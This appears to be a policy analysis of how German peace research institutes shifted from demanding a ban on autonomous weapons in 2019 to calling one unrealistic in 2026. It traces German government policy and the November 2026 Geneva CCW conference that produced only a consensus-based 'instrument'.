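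The 2026 Peace Report treats AI as an aid to verifying arms control. Satellites can now observe almost any point on Earth every few hours, and private groups can use many of the images to check on governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,300 surveillance cameras. No staff can examine all this material closely, so software would sort it and direct inspectors to anything that seems unusual, such as a vehicle at a storage site that should be closed. Peace missions and ceasefire monitors have already tried early systems.

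States will accept such findings only if they trust the tool. A government accused of cheating will ask how the software reached its conclusion, and methods for explaining AI results exist for only a few areas. The eighth recommendation addresses this problem, and a workshop is a sensible if small start. The idea also builds on the team's earlier work, since seven of its eight PRIF members had contributed to the CNTR Monitor, a yearbook on AI and arms control. PRIF (2025) announced the yearbook as a look at technology already in use or close to it instead of at doomsday scenarios. Germany's Foreign Office funds the research group that produces the yearbook.

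These tools suit objects and places that cameras can record, but not the software inside a drone. Software can be hard to judge even for a customer. In the Anthropic case, ABC News reported, government lawyers argued that the Pentagon could not evaluate an AI model as it would physical hardware. The chapter does not suggest how AI might help to verify limits on autonomous weapons.

The editors' joint statement repeats the call for digital sovereignty and recommends a more flexible arms control that includes "new weapons technologies and digital systems". A section on technological disruption lists AI and autonomous systems among the dual-use technologies that weaken arms control and give the "new warlords", the editors' term for heads of state who use force for power and profit, more means of pressure. This is the closest the year's recommendations come to addressing autonomous weapons. The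 statement, which Daase and IFSH's research director Ursula Schröder both signed, asks for neither a ban nor a rule on human control.

### The difference from 2019

The institutes demanded a ban in 2019, and that year's Friedensgutachten named the obstacles in the same chapter. Seven more years have since passed without a treaty, which is evidence against an early success that the 2019 team did not have. Voluntary forums such as REAIM did not exist in 2019 either, so governments that wanted to act had fewer alternatives to a ban.

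Poor prospects cannot fully explain the omission, because the institutes evidently did not limit their recommendations to likely aims. In the same chapter they recommend strengthening the control of biological weapons, though they doubt that the treaty's members will reach a consensus, and they call for the missile moratorium in the middle of an arms race. The verdict on a ban also does not explain why they dropped their 2024 call for common standards on the role of people in warfare. The 2026 report describes such standards at length, and its conclusions name responsibility by design as a way to make arms control more effective, but it contains no recommendation that Germany promote it.

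The change of authors may be part of the reason. None of the six IFSH researchers on the 2019 team worked on the 2026 chapter, though PRIF's Niklas Schörnig worked on both. This is weak evidence, because all four institutes endorsed the recommendations in both years. The 2026 chapter also covers a wider range of topics, from uranium to satellites, which left less room for any one weapon, but the team still included AI in verification twice.

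The institutes themselves give no reason and do not mention their earlier demand. In the 2026 chapter, they do not argue against the moral principle behind that demand, that a machine may not decide over life and death, but they judge that states will not agree to make it law.

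## How did German policymakers respond?

Germany's governing parties promised in 2018 to seek a binding ban on autonomous weapons. The institutes asked for a ban a year later, in the 2019 Friedensgutachten, so the yearbook cannot be the origin of the policy. In spring 2026, the government told parliament that it was still seeking a binding ban. Weeks later, the institutes called such a ban unrealistic, but their doubts have had no visible effect on the policy.

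### Access and citations

The institutes have regular access to the officials they advise, through yearly briefings on the new volume and other meetings. In May 2025 the Foreign Office took part in a Frankfurt workshop on new technologies and arms control, according to the federal government's yearly arms control report to parliament, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (2026). PRIF ran the workshop with the universities of Gießen and Darmstadt. It covered AI's effects on military technology and how AI might help verify nuclear and conventional agreements.

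Such contacts make it hard to trace an idea to its source. The government's report, which the Foreign Office sent to the Bundestag on 6 May 2026, lists verification among the opportunities AI offers. A month later, too late to influence the report, the institutes recommended that Germany promote AI in verification. Officials may have picked up the idea in Frankfurt, or the researchers may have learned there what interested the ministry.

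Two more of the 2026 recommendations were for things Germany was already doing. In 2025 Germany gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons an extra two million euros to help destroy Syria's remaining chemical weapons, and it argued for a working group on verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Such recommendations may help an official defend a budget, but they don't change the policy.

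Explicit references to the yearbook's advice on autonomous weapons are much harder to find than evidence of meetings. In April 2026 the government answered 18 questions on AI, drones and loitering munitions from the AfD, the far-right party that leads the opposition. The reply, the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), cites an earlier parliamentary answer, a NATO strategy and a 46-page AI concept from the Defence Ministry, but not the Friedensgutachten. Ministries seldom name the research behind their positions, so officials may still have read the yearbook, but the reply is not evidence that it influenced them.

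Members of parliament could also draw on *Autonome Waffensysteme*, a full report that the Bundestag's technology assessment committee submitted in October 2020. Its summary alone takes up about a dozen pages, while that year's Friedensgutachten has one paragraph on autonomous weapons.

### A pledge that came first

In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and said they wanted to outlaw them worldwide. The German ambassador Biontino gave the reason that nobody should hand the decision over life and death to a machine, according to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it. The institutes published the same reason a year later.

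German diplomacy was more cautious than the pledge. Germany and France proposed a code of conduct that would keep all present and future weapons under human control. The campaigner Küchenmeister told stol.it that the proposal was a toothless tiger because a code of conduct doesn't bind states under international law.

On 5 June 2019 the Greens, then in opposition, tabled a motion in the Bundestag, *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag* (Keul, Brugger and colleagues, 2019), asking parliament to support a United Nations treaty outlawing autonomous weapons. Like the institutes' demand for a legal ban, the motion went further than the code. The institutes present their volume in June, so the motion and the recommendation appeared at nearly the same time, and it is unlikely that one prompted the other. Both probably owe something to an international campaign that had been calling for such a treaty for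 years.

The Greens joined the next government in December 2021 and took over the Foreign Office. The coalition committed itself to outlawing autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, written for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP) in July 2022, Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022) compared this commitment to "a labour of Sisyphus". Russia had boycotted the Geneva round in March, the month after it invaded Ukraine, and some delegates admitted privately that the talks might have failed. The three researchers thought it was time to consider other formats. The institutes gave their own verdict on a ban four years later.

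The coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats that took office in May 2025 put defence and deterrence through NATO at the centre of its security policy. In its arms control report, the federal government describes arms control as a complement to defence and deterrence. It says that Germany, with France and a group of eleven states, wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. Germany also co-sponsored resolutions on the responsible military use of AI in the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 2024 and 2025.

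Official policy has thus changed less than the institutes' advice. Three successive coalitions wanted to outlaw these weapons, while the institutes went from demanding a ban to calling one unrealistic. One explanation is that as long as the Geneva talks produce no treaty, a government can support a ban without deciding which weapons the Bundeswehr must give up, while researchers who want officials to act on their advice have more reason to drop a demand that is making no progress.

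### What would Germany ban?

The pledge also commits Germany to little because it relies on a narrow definition, which France proposed in 2021 and Germany supports (SWP 2022). A weapon counts as fully autonomous if it can choose a target and decide to attack without any human involvement, and can also alter its strategic mission. Germany and France want to ban such weapons entirely. Weapons that act on their own within limits set by a person are only "partially autonomous", and states would regulate them instead.

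The added condition about the mission changes which weapons count as autonomous. A drone that soldiers send out to hunt for radar stations, and that picks its own target, is autonomous under Dahlmann and Dickow's 2019 definition. Under the Franco-German definition it is only partially autonomous, because it cannot decide to attack a bridge instead. The proposed ban would therefore cover machines that change their own mission, which few commanders would want, but not the kind of weapon that most of the debate is about.

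By April 2026 the government was using slightly different words. The AfD had asked how Germany could argue for bans in Geneva while helping NATO set technical standards for autonomous systems. In its reply, the government distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects the third group and wants international rules for the second. A ban this narrow would be consistent with the NATO work, but the government doesn't specify in the reply how much human control is enough to keep a weapon out of the third group.

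In *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*, an essay for a discussion group named after the Social Democrat Erhard Eppler, Fersen (2026) objects that this leaves open a wide range of cases in which a person still formally approves each attack but the machine suggests the targets, sorts them and sets the pace.

This objection is stronger against where Germany draws the line than against having two tiers. The Red Cross also proposes prohibiting some weapons and setting strict conditions for the rest. Fersen reports that it would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can reliably predict, and those used against people. The Red Cross proposal would prohibit a drone that searches a street for fighters and attacks them by itself, while the German one would probably allow it, subject to rules that nobody has yet agreed on.

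IFSH had raised the question of human control in the Bundestag well before this. In May 2023, a subcommittee on disarmament held a public hearing on the future of global arms control. Dahlmann (2023) submitted a written statement to the hearing on behalf of IFSH alone, *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, which covered the need for action and the options available.

Human control is a better starting point than a list of banned weapons, because a rule about what people must do before an attack still applies after a software update. A year after the hearing, the team Dahlmann led for the 2024 Friedensgutachten recommended common standards for the role of people in warfare. IFSH had already given parliament its own advice on this point. It is unclear whether that advice influenced any members, and German policy in 2026 still rested on the distinction between full and partial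 autonomy that France had proposed in 2021.

### Why the Bundeswehr wants AI in its weapons

The AfD's questions began with a recently announced purchase of loitering munitions, which the party called remarkable because earlier governments had hesitated for almost two decades to give the Bundeswehr armed drones. The government replied with a standard formula and confirmed none of the facts in the preamble to the questions. But it made clear that it considers AI-supported weapons necessary for the armed forces to be able to defend the country, and that it assesses the risks of not using AI as well as those of using it.

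The institutes worry most that such weapons could escalate a crisis by speeding up decisions. The AfD asked a related question, whether mass purchases of AI-supported loitering munitions by NATO states could start an arms race with Russia or China. The German government replied that credible deterrence, including with these munitions, was essential for German security, and that it was working in international forums to promote responsible use.

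That is a serious reason, but deterrence is meant to stop a government from attacking deliberately, and the institutes are concerned about a war that neither side planned. A large stock of loitering munitions could make a deliberate attack less likely and an unplanned war more likely. The government does not weigh these effects against each other in its reply.

The government was similarly brief on drone swarms. The AfD asked whether German defences would become less effective where meaningful human control was no longer possible. The government replied that it saw no such danger, because the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law and its rules of engagement. When the AfD asked who is responsible if faulty software attacks civilians, the government referred back to this answer and added only that lawyers would have to assess each case individually.

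The Bundeswehr faces this difficulty even though it obeys the law. If a hundred drones approach a barracks at once, no operator can examine them one by one. The defenders must either accept that some will get through or set the conditions beforehand and let software choose what to shoot at. Most people would accept the second option here, since nobody is sitting in the drones. Rohrbach wants binding rules, but in *Maschine am Abzug* (2026) she grants that autonomous missile defence can protect civilians. Her strongest objections are to weapons that select people as targets and to systems that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or control.

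She also cautions against relying too much on an operator's approval, because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, especially under time pressure. According to reports on the Israeli system Lavender, soldiers spent only 20 seconds checking each person it had marked as a target in Gaza, often just to confirm that the person was male. The reports show that an army can require human approval without getting much human judgement, though they don't show that German soldiers would act in the same way.

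The Defence Ministry has a chief AI officer and an AI concept that sets out how the armed forces may test and use the technology lawfully and safely. Its contracts also give it a say in how suppliers train their software. Germany endorsed the "Pathways to Action" from the A Coruña summit on military AI, and the government says it is taking them into account in all its relevant regulations. The 2026 arms chapter expressed hope about voluntary commitments of this kind, but here too the government had acted before the chapter came out.

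### The Geneva conference of November 2026

From 16 November 2026, the 128 members of the CCW met in Geneva for the convention's seventh review conference, which had to decide whether to begin negotiations after twelve years of discussion. In September, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia had weakened the text before the group agreed on it. According to Rohrbach, the delegates deleted a reference to ethical standards, an explicit reference to human rights, and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. The institutes had asked for a similar requirement in 2024.

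Support for negotiations was nonetheless broad. Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

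Germany did not join them. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted 26 countries that spoke at least five times at the experts' March session, and Germany was not one of them. This fits poorly with the government's description of itself as a bridge-builder between positions, though that description referred to 2025. The tally is not conclusive, because diplomats do much of their mediating outside the formal meetings and France, Germany's main partner on the issue, was among the active speakers. Still, a country that wanted to be known for leading the effort would probably have spoken more often.

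At the conference, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how little of it survived. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main provisions in square brackets to mark them as disputed. On Friday night, the supporters accepted an "instrument" with no fixed legal status instead of a "protocol". At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". An hour and a half later, both were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

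The talks are to continue for up to two years, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Swiss chair called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that favours new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", and taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026) called it a minimal consensus. Neither Reuters nor Løvold mentions Germany when describing the final hours.

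The institutes' June forecast was therefore right about Geneva. The result also weakens the best practical argument for Germany's narrow ban, that major powers might accept it more easily than a broad one. Those powers did not even agree to mention prohibitions. But the result is only a limited test of the German formula, because the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

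Some observers and former officers told Reuters that states should now be ready to consider a process outside the convention, and Løvold thinks they have no other choice. Such a process would have many potential members. Fersen reports that 163 states in the UN General Assembly supported the call for an agreement from Geneva and five opposed it. Germany was not among the five. A treaty among willing states would not need Russian consent, but Germany would have to decide what its pledge means. If the treaty banned only weapons that are entirely beyond human control, Germany could sign it and barely change its plans. If it banned autonomous attacks on people, as the Red Cross proposes, the Bundeswehr would have to accept limits on its loitering munitions that would not apply to the Russian army.
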